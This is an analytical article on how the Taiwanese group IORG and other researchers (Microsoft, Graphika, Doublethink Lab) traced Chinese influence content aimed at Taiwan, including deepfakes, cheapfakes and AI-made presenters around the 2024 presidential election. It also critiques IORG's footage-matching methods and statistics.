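# IORG on generative AI in Chinese influence content aimed at Taiwan

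## What IORG is and how it links content to China

The Taiwan Information Environment Research Center (IORG) is a Taiwanese civil society organisation that studies how the People's Republic of China (PRC) and its ruling Chinese Communist Party (CCP) try to shape public opinion in Taiwan through Mandarin-language media. Some of the material aimed at Taiwan is now made with generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video, usually from a written instruction. It is hard to measure how much generative AI has added to Chinese influence work, partly because researchers must first show that a given post or video comes from China.

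People from journalism, social science, data engineering and activism founded IORG in 2019 as the Information Operations Research Group, and it kept the initials when it changed its name, according to IORG (2020). It is a registered legal entity based in Taipei. Besides doing research, it trains schoolteachers and runs workshops on judging whether information is credible. Its policy is to publish findings, methods, data and code by default. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that part of its funding comes from the US and European governments and from Taiwanese academic institutions. Because IORG studies hostility to America, its American funding raises a question about its neutrality, though outsiders can check some of its judgements using its open data.

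On its website, IORG summarises its research without mentioning AI. It says the CCP has long manipulated information to discredit democratic government, divide the Taiwanese public and glorify China, and that Taiwanese politicians, commentators and anonymous accounts are key to spreading this material. It also says the CCP has infiltrated schools, folk religion and neighbourhood administration with some success.

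The presidential election of 13 January 2024 drew the most attention to the subject. William Lai (Lai Ching-te) of the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which Beijing accuses of seeking independence, won with 40.05% of the vote. Hou You-yi of the Kuomintang (KMT), the larger opposition party, which favours closer ties with China, took 33.49%, and Ko Wen-je of the Taiwan People's Party took 26.46%, according to official figures in the Taipei Times (2024). It was the DPP's third presidential victory in a row, but the party lost its legislative majority the same day, winning 51 of the 113 seats to the KMT's 52, according to International IDEA's *Taiwan* (2024).

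IORG usually refers to foreign influence activity as "foreign information manipulation and interference" (FIMI). A deepfake is audio or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. A cheapfake can be made without AI, by ordinary editing or by presenting real footage in a false context. For example, after a fatal boat accident near the Taiwanese-run island of Kinmen in February 2024, posts claimed that fishermen from the Chinese province of Fujian had besieged the island. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Fishy Tales* traced videos circulating after the accident to television news and social media clips of earlier events. In October 2024, IORG's co-director Chihhao Yu judged in *Taiwan Counters FIMI* (Yu, 2024) that cheapfakes and unverified audio recordings had more impact on the 2024 election than deepfake videos did.

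### Narratives as well as falsehoods

IORG often examines what story a claim belongs to, who started the story and who passed it on, rather than checking whether the claim is true, as a fact-checker would. *U.S. skepticism originates from Taiwan, CCP follows, amid U.S. Afghan withdrawal* (2021), an early IORG study, lists 11 narratives then circulating in Taiwan. It marks some as false comparisons ("Today Afghanistan, tomorrow Taiwan") and others as impossible to disprove. It marks two as correct because they were accurate quotations, one from the New York Times and one from Donald Trump. It still includes them because people were using them to argue that the United States would abandon Taiwan or bring it trouble.

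IORG uses the term "US skepticism" for unreasonable or manipulative narratives that urge Taiwan to keep its distance from the United States. In 2023 it published a larger study of 84 such narratives from the previous three years. Taiwanese actors had created 44 of them. Actors tied to the PRC had amplified 70, the Taipei Times reported, suggesting that Chinese bodies were much more often distributors than authors. According to Yu, the narratives of 2021 mostly described deals that ignored Taiwan's interests, while those of 2022 and 2023 described an American plan to destroy the island. IORG used AI as a research tool and attributed the result to "human-AI collaborative" work, according to Focus Taiwan's *Most 'America skepticism' discourse in Taiwan originates locally* (2023).

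IORG's widely quoted finding that over half of the narratives began in Taiwan depends on a few uncertain classifications. Its coding sheet lists a creator and a place of origin for each narrative. At least four of those coded as Taiwanese began as anonymous messages on LINE, a chat app, and an anonymous message doesn't reveal its sender's nationality. Another came from a hijacked account on PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board. Whoever took over the account posed as a pomelo farmer and blamed a visit by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, for China's ban on the fruit. Without those five, the Taiwanese count falls to 39 of 84, or 46%. Reclassifying two would bring it to exactly half. The broader pattern holds because most of the Taiwanese entries name a known politician, broadcaster or newspaper, but "about half" would be safer wording.

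Eleven days before the vote, IORG applied the same approach to elections. IORG's *Troublemaker or Chess Piece* (2024), its Report 54, describes seven types of story about Taiwan and the United States that commonly appear before presidential elections:

- Washington regards a certain Taiwanese politician or party as a troublemaker.
- Washington is using Taiwan as a chess piece.
- Washington is uncertain about, or reassured by, a certain politician.
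- The United States and China are jointly administering Taiwan.
- Washington is pushing, or blocking, talks between Taiwan and China.
- Washington is interfering in Taiwan's elections.
- Taiwan is relying on American support to plot for independence.

In 2023 the "troublemaker" and "uncertain" stories mainly targeted Lai and the DPP. The "chess piece" story targets Taiwan as a whole and recurs in every campaign. IORG classes the seven types as manipulation because they often rest on thin evidence, over-interpretation or pure speculation. This criterion is broader than falsehood and would also cover plenty of ordinary campaign talk. A Taiwanese voter may have good reasons to doubt American promises. Yu accepts this, since he advises Taiwan's government to address legitimate scepticism and stop making unsubstantiated accusations of foreign interference. He also regards the mixing of foreign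 messaging with genuine domestic argument as the most serious threat Taiwan faces in this area.

That entanglement limits what studying narratives can prove. If a Taiwanese commentator, a Chinese newspaper and an anonymous account all call Taiwan a chess piece, the shared phrase does not show that any of them are working together. IORG therefore looked for a firmer link in the footage.

### How IORG matches footage

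By late 2023 IORG had found that Chinese state outlets relied heavily on Taiwanese television. IORG counted appearances in state media videos on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, for *Top Taiwanese Commentator Featured in PRC State Media Douyin Videos 2023Q3* (2023). The ten most-used Taiwanese talk-show commentators featured in 2.41 times as many videos as Taiwan's president and the presidential candidates combined. Two accounts of the Fujian Daily News Group, the newspaper company of the CCP's Fujian committee, carried about three quarters of that material. IORG describes the practice as using Taiwanese voices to criticise Taiwan.

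IORG's most detailed case is Report 71, on a TikTok account called Two Tea Eggs. The account posted the most-viewed TikTok video about the Kinmen accident, in which a Chinese speedboat capsized on 14 February 2024 and two of the four people aboard died. China blamed Taiwan, but Taiwan's coast guard said the boat had entered prohibited waters, as Hong Kong Free Press' *2 Chinese nationals die in boat accident off Taiwan islands* (2024) reported. IORG suspected that Two Tea Eggs was a proxy account, one that looks independent but that a PRC body controls or works with. To test this, IORG compared videos from Two Tea Eggs and other anonymous TikTok accounts, 74 in all, with videos from five state-linked Douyin accounts, first by sound and then by picture.

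To compare the sound of videos, IORG first transcribes each one with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Many Mandarin characters share a pronunciation, so Whisper may write the same person's name differently in two transcripts. IORG therefore converts the text into Roman letters, so that words that sound alike also look alike. A program then records every run of ten characters in each transcript (the first to the tenth, the second to the eleventh, and so on). The similarity score for a pair of videos is the number of runs that match exactly. For example, a shared passage of 50 characters adds 41 to the score.

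IORG does not say whether the ten characters in a match are Chinese characters or Roman letters. This matters because two unrelated videos would seldom share a phrase of ten Chinese characters by accident, while ten Roman letters cover only two or three syllables, and any two political videos would share some sequences that short. IORG also gives no minimum score, so the reliability of the matches depends heavily on the stage at which it confirmed them.

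IORG also used that stage to catch Whisper's errors. When a video contained no speech, Whisper sometimes transcribed words anyway. These included "Thank for watching" [sic], an appeal to like, subscribe and donate to a programme called Mingjing and Diandian, and a line advertising a television series. Two videos without speech could therefore have matched on words nobody had spoken. IORG kept these false transcriptions in the data during the analysis and removed them when it confirmed the results.

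The picture comparison is cruder. IORG shrinks each video to 460 by 240 pixels, takes a frame every two seconds and averages the colour of each pixel across all the frames, which produces a single blurry image representing the whole video. Computers store a colour as amounts of red, green and blue, normally from 0 to 255, and IORG counts a pixel as identical in two videos when all three amounts differ by less than 30. It treats videos with more identical pixels as more similar.

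Averaging discards the order of events, but it works well for finding re-uploaded copies of whole videos. Blurring a logo in one corner changes only a small part of the image, while cropping or zooming changes nearly all of it. IORG lists detecting crops, zooms and rotations as future work. It also lists facial recognition, which it had added by the time it counted Taiwanese faces in state media clips from late 2025. The sound method is better at finding short excerpts, such as a few seconds of a talk show inside a heavily edited video, but it doesn't work where nobody speaks.

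### What the matches can prove

The sound comparison produced 106 confirmed matches between Two Tea Eggs and the five Douyin accounts. The matches involved 66 of the 536 Two Tea Eggs videos that IORG examined, or about one in eight. In 59 matches, the shared footage came from Taiwanese political talk shows. Much of the rest showed Chinese officials giving interviews and press conferences.

| Douyin account | Controlled by | Matches | Earlier on TikTok | Douyin views | TikTok views |
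|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strait Herald | Fujian Daily News Group | 32 | 10 | 547,798 | 1,061,220 |
| Taiwan.cn | CCP Taiwan Work Office | 31 | 14 | 302,426 | 695,470 |
| Taihai Net | Fujian Daily News Group | 26 | 8 | 857,654 | 919,861 |
| Huaxia Jingwei | State-sanctioned private company | 15 | 10 | 1,146 | 352,144 |
| Haixia Net | Fujian Daily News Group | 2 | 2 | 2,034 | 29,700 |
| Total | | 106 | 44 | 1,711,058 | 3,058,395 |

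In 44 of the 106 matches, Two Tea Eggs posted before Douyin, by between 20 minutes and about 20 days. A fan of Chinese state media who copied clips from Douyin could not have posted them first. The zoom and crop of the footage agreed in 83 matches and the length in 29, but the subtitles or other text agreed in only one, and the logos and visual effects in none. IORG infers that separate editors were cutting the same raw material in some coordinated way. Yu told reporters that similar posts appearing at the same moment across several accounts were an even stronger sign of coordination with Chinese actors, according to Defense One's *How China used TikTok, AI, and big data to target Taiwan's elections*.

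This is decent evidence, but the figure of 44 is a count of matches, not videos. Suppose Strait Herald posts a clip on Monday, Two Tea Eggs copies it on TikTok on Tuesday, and Taihai Net posts it on Wednesday. The table would show one match in which TikTok came later and one in which it came earlier, although the TikTok video was a copy. With 106 matches spread over 66 videos, such overlaps must be common. The 62 matches in which TikTok came later can belong to at most 62 different videos, so the published totals show only that at least four videos, and at most 44, preceded every state version IORG found.

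The same pattern could also have an innocent explanation. A striking exchange from a Taiwanese talk show may already be circulating as a clip before Two Tea Eggs or Strait Herald uses it. Both could then pick it up independently, in either order, with the same length and framing. Taiwan News, covering a talk Yu gave in Washington on 8 April 2024, reported that the Kinmen video appeared first on YouTube, before it reached Two Tea Eggs and the Douyin accounts. IORG did not publish a comparison with ordinary Taiwanese political accounts on TikTok, which would have shown how often such coincidences happen. All 74 accounts in its sample had already come up in its earlier work.

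IORG's wording is about right when it calls Two Tea Eggs a "likely" proxy under the control of PRC state media and adds that it has not identified which PRC body is in charge. It is more specific about a smaller account, Wan-Wan Generator, which it considers a likely proxy of the Fujian Daily News Group. The picture comparison found five videos on that account that were nearly identical to Strait Herald's. Two of them went up on TikTok, with the newspaper's logo still visible, between two and six hours before Strait Herald posted them on Douyin. An outsider could hardly have copied those two from Douyin, though Strait Herald may have released them earlier somewhere else. Two other accounts, What Does Taiwan Say and Sitting in a Well Looking at the Sky, only reposted videos that Strait Herald had already published, with the logo blurred, and IORG leaves open whether volunteers run these accounts.

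Public footage is generally not enough to establish with certainty who is behind an account. Radio Free Asia's *Cross-strait shadows* (2025) describes a case in which investigators could trace messages and money. Taiwanese authorities arrested a radio host and his wife in October 2024. A reporter at Fujian's state broadcaster had allegedly sent him scripts, reviewed the videos he made from them and arranged payment of about NT$840,000 (US$25,500) between 2020 and 2023.

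### Did TikTok widen the audience?

IORG also argues that the arrangement widens the content's audience. It reports that videos from Two Tea Eggs with shared footage drew 3.06 million views on TikTok, against 1.71 million for the matching Douyin posts, and presents this as a 1.79-fold amplification. But the 66 TikTok videos had only 2.03 million views in total. IORG added up views for each match, so it counted a video that matched three Douyin posts three times. Counting each TikTok video once and leaving the Douyin figure unchanged gives a ratio of 1.19. The Douyin total may also contain repeats, in which case the real ratio would be higher, but the published tables do not allow a proper correction.

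The report's most dramatic figure, a 307-fold amplification of Huaxia Jingwei's material, mostly reflects how few people watched the originals. Fifteen matches totaled 1,146 Douyin views, an average of 76. Without that account, the overall ratio drops from 1.79 to 1.58, even before any correction for repeats.

Two Tea Eggs' videos with shared footage were also less popular than its others. The 66 averaged 30,790 views each, and the other 470 averaged 42,073. Accounts that reposted state videos almost unchanged did worse. On five such TikTok accounts, 23 near-identical videos drew 171,927 views, about 35% of what the same videos drew on Douyin. IORG concludes that propaganda works better on TikTok when someone recuts it for an unofficial account. That may be true, but audience size could explain much of the gap. Two Tea Eggs already had a much bigger following than most of the reposting accounts,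 and averaged around 40,000 views a video, while three of the five averaged between 4,000 and about 6,000.

Far more Taiwanese people use TikTok than Douyin, so a TikTok view is more likely than a Douyin view to come from Taiwan, whatever the total view counts. IORG has no data on where the viewers lived or whether the videos changed anyone's mind. A later IORG poll found that Taiwanese TikTok users felt warmer towards China, but the poll can't establish whether the app caused this.

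An accident a month after the election prompted Report 71, so the Kinmen video cannot have swayed the vote. The report also does not concern AI-made footage. The clips IORG traced came largely from real broadcasts of commentators and officials, with their words unaltered, and the only AI in the study was the software that transcribed them. IORG's method detects reused footage, so it would not have identified synthetic video. A newly generated clip has no earlier original to match, and if two accounts had posted the same deepfake, the program would have reported shared footage without indicating that it was fake.

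## AI-made audio and video in the January 2024 election

IORG compares cheapfakes with deepfakes in a short passage headed "AI's Role" in its October 2024 report. Yu writes that Taiwanese and international journalists and researchers had found multiple cases of people using AI to interfere in elections, citing two works by the Taiwan FactCheck Center, one by Wang and one by Microsoft. He then calls unverified audio and cheapfake videos "more impactful than deepfake videos" but gives no source, figure or example.

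IORG does not seem to have published an AI case of its own from the campaign. The articles it lists between December 2023 and September 2025 cover opinion polls, YouTube viewing, the state of Taiwan's information environment and government policy, and none has AI in its title. Most of what is known about the individual fakes comes from the FactCheck Center, which asked outside experts to examine several of them, and from the Investigation Bureau of Taiwan's Ministry of Justice.

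### Real footage with a false voice

The campaign's first known fake was a 58-second audio file, emailed to several Taiwanese newsrooms on the evening of 16 August 2023, while Lai was on his way to or in Paraguay on an official visit. The sender said it came from an internal meeting of Ko Wen-je's Taiwan People's Party. In it, a voice resembling Ko's says in disjointed sentences that people were paid to turn out for Lai in the United States. The party immediately called the recording a fake. The Investigation Bureau tested it with detection software and announced on 25 August that it was very probably a deepfake, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *2024選舉查證筆記第一集* (2023). *AI Disinformation Attacks and Taiwan's Responses during the 2024 Presidential Election* (Hung, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that other experts, consulted by a fact-checking organisation, found it hard to tell whether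 the recording was forged. Neither account identifies the sender or offers evidence of a link to China.

In November an obscure YouTube account posted a 27-second video in which Lai appeared to praise a joint KMT and Taiwan People's Party ticket, which the two parties were then negotiating. The footage was genuine and showed Lai speaking to reporters on 16 November. He had said that the two parties did not represent mainstream opinion, and whoever made the video removed the "not". In *【謠言風向球】賴清德說藍白合是對的組合?*, FactCheck Center reporters 陳 and 陳 compared the video with live broadcasts of the event and found visible cuts at 11, 17 and 22 seconds, lip movements that did not match the words, and none of the background noise of an outdoor interview. A statistician at National Cheng Kung University analysed the video with his own software and thought the picture was probably a conventional edit, with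 no face swap. Two other academics judged the voice to be AI-made because it was too low for Lai's, though one said that complete certainty would require analysing the sound's frequencies. YouTube removed the video before it spread widely, and the reporters mention no Chinese connection.

That video is hard to classify because its picture is a cheapfake but its voice probably isn't. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Seeing is not believing* (2023) still classifies it as a deepfake.

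A similar dub appeared in late December, made from a 2022 interview that Rob Wittman, vice chairman of the US House Armed Services Committee, gave to a Washington television station. Wittman had talked about Ukraine and called for more sanctions on Russia, but the dub used a synthetic voice to make him endorse Lai and his running mate, Hsiao Bi-khim. According to Li (2024), in *Seeing is not believing (part II)*, the video probably started on a private TikTok account before other users reposted it on Reddit, Facebook and PTT. The FactCheck Center found the original interview, and the two voices did not match. Li points out that few Taiwanese know Wittman's voice, so they would have found flaws much harder to notice than in a fake of Lai.

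The Wittman video appears to support Lai, but the Facebook posts that shared it presented it as the first time Washington had taken sides in the election. This fits the story of American interference, one of the seven election stories in IORG's Report 54. The video's maker may have wanted to embarrass Lai or may have been a clumsy supporter. Li does not identify the maker or link the video to China.

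A deepfake of Xi Jinping shows that guesses about a video's origin can be badly wrong. In the video, which circulated on TikTok in December, Xi tells Taiwanese voters to cherish their vote. The Taiwan FactCheck Center matched it to 2018 news footage in which Xi never mentions Taiwan, and noticed a thin line across his forehead where software had probably altered the face. One of the first accounts to post the video often mocked Xi, and had labelled it with an insulting nickname for him. Other users then added captions saying that he supported the opposition candidates. A video posted to mock Xi thus came to look like evidence of his preferences, which could have happened without anyone in Beijing being involved.

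### Synthetic presenters and the rumour about Lai

In the last weeks of the campaign, videos of computer-generated presenters reading scripts became common. In the best-known set, virtual hosts read from *The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen*, a digital book of baseless rumours about the outgoing president that surfaced in late 2023. These videos spread on X, Facebook and other sites shortly before the vote.

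The evidence of Chinese involvement is strongest for these videos. Zhang (2024), in *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars*, an analysis for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, attributes the campaign to the CCP and connects it with Spamouflage, a long-running China-linked network of fake accounts. Li reports that the Investigation Bureau found that Facebook pages, including some run from Cambodia and Myanmar, had boosted the videos, which then reached Taiwanese groups about entertainment, religion and community affairs. Pages run from abroad are consistent with a Chinese operation but do not by themselves show who paid for it.

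Such videos were quick and easy to make. *【謠言風向球】選舉傳言新招! 用AI生成的政治影音 再用假帳號擴散* describes how a FactCheck Center reporter, 陳, fed part of an article into freely available tools and had a watchable video in two minutes. A complete one, with a presenter, narration, subtitles and changing pictures, took less than half an hour and required no technical skill.

The same reporter looked at how one of these videos spread. In the video, a female presenter with unnatural eyes and lips repeats a rumour, about ten years old, that Lai has mistresses. The center found 101 Facebook accounts that had publicly posted, shared or commented on it. Of these, 98 had published their first public item between 16 September and 1 December 2022, and 94 showed nothing but a profile picture. Another such video appeared on eight YouTube channels on 25 December. Three of the channels were created that day, and two others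 seemed to have belonged to foreigners who once posted material unrelated to Taiwanese politics. The operators had apparently bought or set up disposable accounts in bulk. The center's monitoring at the time suggested that the videos had little influence.

The presenter also claimed that Lai had children with his mistresses, and that part of the rumour spread quickly a few days before the vote. On 9 January, accounts on X, Facebook and TikTok simultaneously posted a doctored version of *On the Road*, a Lai campaign film released a week earlier. The doctored version uses a synthetic voice and lip movements to make Lai seem to admit to having an illegitimate child and to worry that a scandal will come out. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the 2024 Taiwan Presidential Election* (Friedrich Naumann Foundation, 2025) gives this account, summarising research by Austin Wang, a political scientist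 who is probably the Wang whom Yu cites.

The foundation's dates need correcting. At one point it puts the surge on 9 January 2025, "about two weeks before the election", but Taiwan voted on 13 January 2024. Hung and colleagues also report that the rumour reached the mainstream media on 9 and 10 January 2024, so the surge came four days before the vote. The foundation also says the altered video first appeared in November 2023, but the original film was not released until January, so the November item was presumably another video about the same rumour.

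According to the foundation, channels that spread the doctored video also shared Chinese state media, and the video contained many simplified Chinese characters, which mainland China uses and Taiwan does not. Both details suggest a mainland connection but do not identify anyone.

AI's contribution to the rumour is even harder to determine. At about the same time, a hacker forum user who had joined on 7 January posted a supposed paternity test, and an X account publicised it in its only post. Hung and colleagues report that a KMT legislative candidate and a former legislator then repeated the story in public. They classify the whole episode as AI-generated content but give no evidence that anyone used AI to make the test. Wang found that public interest in the rumour jumped after the doctored film spread, but the test, the film and the press coverage all appeared within days of one another,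 so the jump cannot be attributed to the film alone.

### The vote-fraud videos

Fact-checkers' accounts of the AI-made videos give no view counts, but a YouTube compilation of supposed vote rigging had 2.05 million views by the end of January. It began circulating on 14 January, the day after the election, and strings together 28 clips that members of the public filmed while watching the count. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【易生誤解】網傳影片「這不是作票!什麼才是作票」?* (2024) traced 16 of them to particular polling stations by interviewing election officials and observers. Two showed the base of a ballot box, which the people filming had mistaken for a secret compartment. The other 14 showed real mistakes, such as a misread number or a mark in the wrong place, all of which staff corrected on the spot. The remaining 12 clips were too fragmentary to trace.

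Some material was more deliberate. In an 18-second clip bearing a TikTok account's name, an official calls out a vote for Ko, candidate number one. The picture then jumps to a close-up of a colleague marking a vote for Lai, candidate number two. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【事實釐清】網傳影片「這就是台灣選舉,喊一號畫二號…人工驗票就是會有很大的問題」?* (2024) found two apparent cuts between the call and the mark. Making such a clip requires only a basic editing app.

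IORG found more vote-fraud videos on TikTok than on YouTube, and more views for them, according to Li's *Dissecting the false claims of electoral fraud* (2024). Li gives no figures and does not explain how IORG separated accusations from rebuttals. That distinction could matter a good deal, because Li, Wang and Wang (2025) found in *Understanding Voter Fraud Misinformation Videos on YouTube during Taiwan 2024 Election* that accounts aligned with the DPP produced the most YouTube videos about ballot fraud, and that channels linked to the party often refuted the claims. The election commission's complaints to TikTok provide a rough check on timing. Of the 105 it had filed by 22 January, 95 came after the vote, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan’s CEC battles misinformation on TikTok* (2024).

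Defense One reported that Eve Chiu, the FactCheck Center's editor-in-chief, had pointed to efforts to use generative AI to fake videos of officials stuffing ballot boxes and destroying ballots. Her own organisation's work, as Li summarises it, does not support this. Li writes that most of the false claims about the count misrepresented real events or exaggerated faults that staff had quickly fixed. Li mentions one manipulated video, which was spliced from different counting scenes, but no AI-generated videos.

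The most likely explanation is that two subjects got mixed up. The article paraphrases Chiu without giving an example, then immediately discusses the Wittman deepfake. She may also have been thinking of a rumour from before the vote that Washington had sent a technical team into the election commission's data centre to help the DPP cheat. The people behind that rumour did use AI to make many versions of picture cards, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【謠言風向球】開票之夜民主當家 全民抓漏錯假訊息*. But those were static images about a different claim. Hung and colleagues also include the post-election videos in a list of AI-enabled disinformation, again without identifying a generated one. The center's individual checks deserve more weight than either statement, because its staff matched clips to polling stations and spoke to people who had been there.

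There is also little to connect these videos with China. Li says it is difficult to identify who made them, but many seem to come from people who were in the polling stations, with captions in a colloquial Taiwanese style, and Taiwanese influencers did a lot to spread them.

### What "more impactful" could mean

If Yu meant that cheapfakes were more numerous, the evidence supports him, at least for most of the campaign. In late December 2023 the Taiwan FactCheck Center still described cheapfakes as the most common form of false audio and video about the election, and deepfakes as relatively few. Several of the AI videos appeared later, so this description does not cover the final weeks. Taiwan AI Labs, a research organisation that looks for coordinated accounts, examined the 200 videos shared most in coordinated Facebook groups. It suspected automatic generation, including simple text-to-speech,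 in seven of them (3.5%), according to Hung and colleagues.

He may have been thinking of audience size. The compilation drew 2.05 million views, while an altered Lai video came down early and empty accounts pushed the presenter videos, which is consistent with this. But this compares one popular cheapfake with AI videos for which the reports above give no audience figures, and the cheapfake may owe its popularity to its subject and to the influencers who shared it. A claim that the election was stolen, made to disappointed voters on the night of the result, would probably have spread widely whatever the technique.

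Changing votes is a harder standard, and the compilation could not have met it because it appeared after the vote. It could only have affected trust in the count. Yu cites no survey or experiment comparing how cheapfakes and deepfakes affect voters. Zhang thought the Chinese campaigns he examined, including the AI presenters, probably had minimal impact on the integrity of the result.

The other half of Yu's comparison, unverified audio, is a bigger problem because an unverified recording may or may not have been made with AI. The Ko recording was unverified when it reached newsrooms, and nine days later the Investigation Bureau said it was very probably a deepfake. Microsoft also suspected the use of AI in a recording attributed to the businessman Terry Gou that surfaced on election day.

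Detection software does not always show whether a recording was made with AI. At a workshop in July 2024, Lee Chih-te, head of the Asia Fact Check Lab, said his team had tested a recording in which Lai seems to criticise Tsai (陳, 2024, *面對AI假訊息挑戰 專家籲工具與人協作的重要性*). The software found no obvious edits, and the voice closely matched Lai's. But the team traced the file to an account on a Chinese social media platform that had posted false information before, and noticed that the speaker never paused or took a breath. Lee concluded that somebody had very probably made the recording with AI.

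Yu's term "cheap-fake" is also imprecise. He defines it by lack of sophistication and does not say that it excludes AI, so a crude AI dub such as the altered Lai video could count as a cheap-fake under his definition and a deepfake under the FactCheck Center's. His sentence therefore does not show that AI mattered less than older methods. If the recordings he had in mind were AI-made, it could even mean that AI-made audio mattered more than AI-made video.

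## How IORG's findings compare with those of Microsoft, Graphika and Doublethink Lab

Microsoft, the American network-analysis company Graphika and Doublethink Lab, a Taipei group that studies Chinese disinformation, also investigated influence activity around the 2024 election. Their accounts of AI differ widely from one another and from IORG's, more because the groups examined different things than because they disagreed about the facts. Microsoft reported a surge of AI-made content from China, while Graphika described more than 800 apparently fake Facebook profiles without mentioning AI. Doublethink Lab presented generative AI and influencers as China's new tools, and IORG gave AI a few sentences.

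### What each group examined

Before the vote, IORG mainly measured Chinese state media. *Top Taiwanese Commentator Featured in PRC State Media Douyin Videos 2023Q4* (2024) counted how often, and for how long, Taiwanese politicians appeared in state outlets' Douyin videos. In October and November 2023, this measure rose by about 71% for Hou and 64% for Ko, and barely changed for Lai. Hou's and Ko's parties were negotiating a joint ticket in November, so some of the rise may be ordinary news coverage. Attribution is easy here because the outlets are openly Chinese. It is harder for anonymous TikTok accounts, where IORG has to rely on matching footage. Neither method would identify AI-made material.

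Microsoft starts from networks of accounts that it already tracks. Its *Same targets, new playbooks* (2024) focuses on Storm-1376, the company's name for Spamouflage, which Microsoft describes as linked to the CCP and active across more than 175 websites and 58 languages. Microsoft does not explain how it assigned the accounts posting about Taiwan to this network, so readers have to take more on trust than they do with IORG, which publishes its matches. One clue is that the same AI-made news presenter appears in videos about Myanmar and in videos aimed at Taiwan. But the presenters came from commercial software, and another customer might have been able to use the same face.

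Zhang's analysis of the same network for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) gives more of the evidence. The accounts attacking Lai had previously attacked Chinese dissidents and spread disinformation about Japan's release of treated wastewater, which strongly suggests a common operator. Zhang also notes that they tended to post between 9am and 9pm Beijing time. This is weaker evidence that the operators were in mainland China than it seems, because Taipei is in the same time zone.

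Graphika looked for coordinated behaviour. Its *Agitate the Debate*, which uses data up to early December 2023, describes Facebook profiles that posed as Taiwanese residents and shared videos from a TikTok and YouTube persona called Agitate Taiwan. The videos favoured the KMT and attacked its rivals. Different profiles published identical posts within minutes of each other and "checked in" to the same café on the same day. They also shared TikTok links containing the same identification number. In Graphika's tests, TikTok generated a new number for each browsing session, so one person had probably copied the links for several accounts. Graphika had high confidence that the activity was coordinated, but did not attribute it to China or anyone else.

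Agitate Taiwan and Two Tea Eggs, the TikTok account that IORG later traced, both recut Taiwanese news and talk-show footage into short political videos. IORG could go further than Graphika in attribution because it compared Two Tea Eggs' videos with those of Chinese state outlets on Douyin, and Graphika's report includes no such comparison.

Doublethink Lab combined monitoring with questions about what voters believed. At its press conference on 19 January 2024, its analysts said they found it difficult to separate manipulation from genuine public opinion, Taiwan News reported. One of them, Jerry Yu (not IORG's Chihhao Yu), called December a turning point and said Chinese operators had waited for conflict to emerge before releasing false stories about Tsai's supposed secret history. The article also reports that influencers had a strong effect on people, "an increase of about 18% to 40%"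 on two years earlier. This could mean a rise from 18% to 40% or a rise of between 18% and 40%, and neither reading shows how many influencers worked with China.

IORG and Doublethink Lab both presented their work at an April 2024 roundtable in Washington hosted by the German Marshall Fund (GMF), an American policy organisation. According to GMF's *Election Interference and Information Manipulation*, Doublethink Lab found that the largest campaigns relied more on unofficial accounts than those of 2022 had. Official Chinese voices often amplified disinformation that anonymous accounts or pro-KMT media had posted first. IORG similarly found that Chinese bodies distributed many more US-skeptic narratives than they created.

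| Group | Main evidence | Link to China | AI content reported for the election | Scale and effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IORG | State media videos, TikTok accounts, narratives, polls | Official outlets and matched footage | No case of its own; cites other groups | Cheapfakes and unverified audio "more impactful" than deepfake video |
| Microsoft | Account networks it tracks across platforms | Membership of a CCP-linked network | Gou recording, presenters, memes of Lai | A surge, with no totals; low impact |
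| Graphika | Over 800 Facebook profiles, 13 pages, one TikTok account, one YouTube channel | None claimed | None | Little genuine engagement |
| Doublethink Lab | Monitoring of campaigns, voters' beliefs | Press accounts give no method | Videos based on the Tsai book | More use of unofficial accounts; effect left open |

### Which material was AI-made

Microsoft's most specific case is a set of audio clips that Storm-1376 posted on election day. In them, a voice like Terry Gou's endorses one of the presidential candidates. Gou, the owner of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, had left the race in November 2023 and formally endorsed nobody. A forged letter endorsing the same candidate had circulated a few days earlier. Fact-checkers debunked the letter, and Gou's campaign threatened legal action.

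Microsoft calls the voice "likely AI-generated, as Gou made no such statement". If Gou never made the endorsement, somebody forged it, but that does not show that they used AI. A human mimic or a careful editor could also have done it. Microsoft may have technical evidence that it did not publish. Elsewhere it calls the clips "suspected" AI, which is the safer wording for anyone repeating the case.

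The evidence is firmer for the presenters and memes. Storm-1376 had used AI-made news presenters since at least February 2023, and Microsoft saw more of them in the months around the election. Some were made with CapCut, a video tool owned by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. In December the network promoted a daily series of AI-made images that counted down to the DPP's removal from power. The images carried accusations, written in the simplified characters used in mainland China, that Lai had embezzled infrastructure funds. Microsoft says Storm-1376 amplified several items on the company's timeline of AI content in the election campaign and created content in at least two campaigns. It does not claim that the network made everything on the timeline.

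Microsoft adds that it had never before seen a state actor use AI content to try to influence a foreign election, and it repeats the claim in *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* (2024), a blog post published with the report. The claim covers only what Microsoft had observed, and other governments may have done the same thing unnoticed.

The lack of any mention of AI in Graphika's findings is harder to interpret. The firm could recognise AI presenters, since Microsoft cites a February 2023 Graphika report as its source for Storm-1376's early use of them. In the Agitate Taiwan network, Graphika noted only a few profile photographs with altered faces and did not name the software used. Its data also end before most of the election's AI videos appeared. This one large network seems to have relied on ordinary editing, but that is little evidence of what the rest of the campaign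 used.

Classification may also explain part of the difference. Austin Wang found that many of the Facebook accounts spreading the doctored version of Lai's campaign film had profile pictures made with image generators or face-swapping software, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation. Wang counted those accounts as AI-generated, whereas Graphika might have called similar pictures "edited".

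Doublethink Lab's AI evidence centres on *The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen*, a 300-page book sent out as spam. Researchers were puzzled at first, because hardly anyone reads a document that long when it arrives as spam, but they then realised that it served as a script for AI-made videos, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), which quotes Doublethink Lab's Tim Niven. One of the two case studies in *From Taipei to Brussels* (Ferenczy and Lau, 2025) also covers the book and the use of generative AI. Lau works at Doublethink Lab.

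GMF goes further and calls the book itself AI-generated, without giving evidence. In the book's file, Zhang found traces of WPS, a Chinese word processor seldom used outside the mainland. The traces help show where somebody prepared the document, but not whether a person or a machine wrote it. The good evidence of AI use is for the videos.

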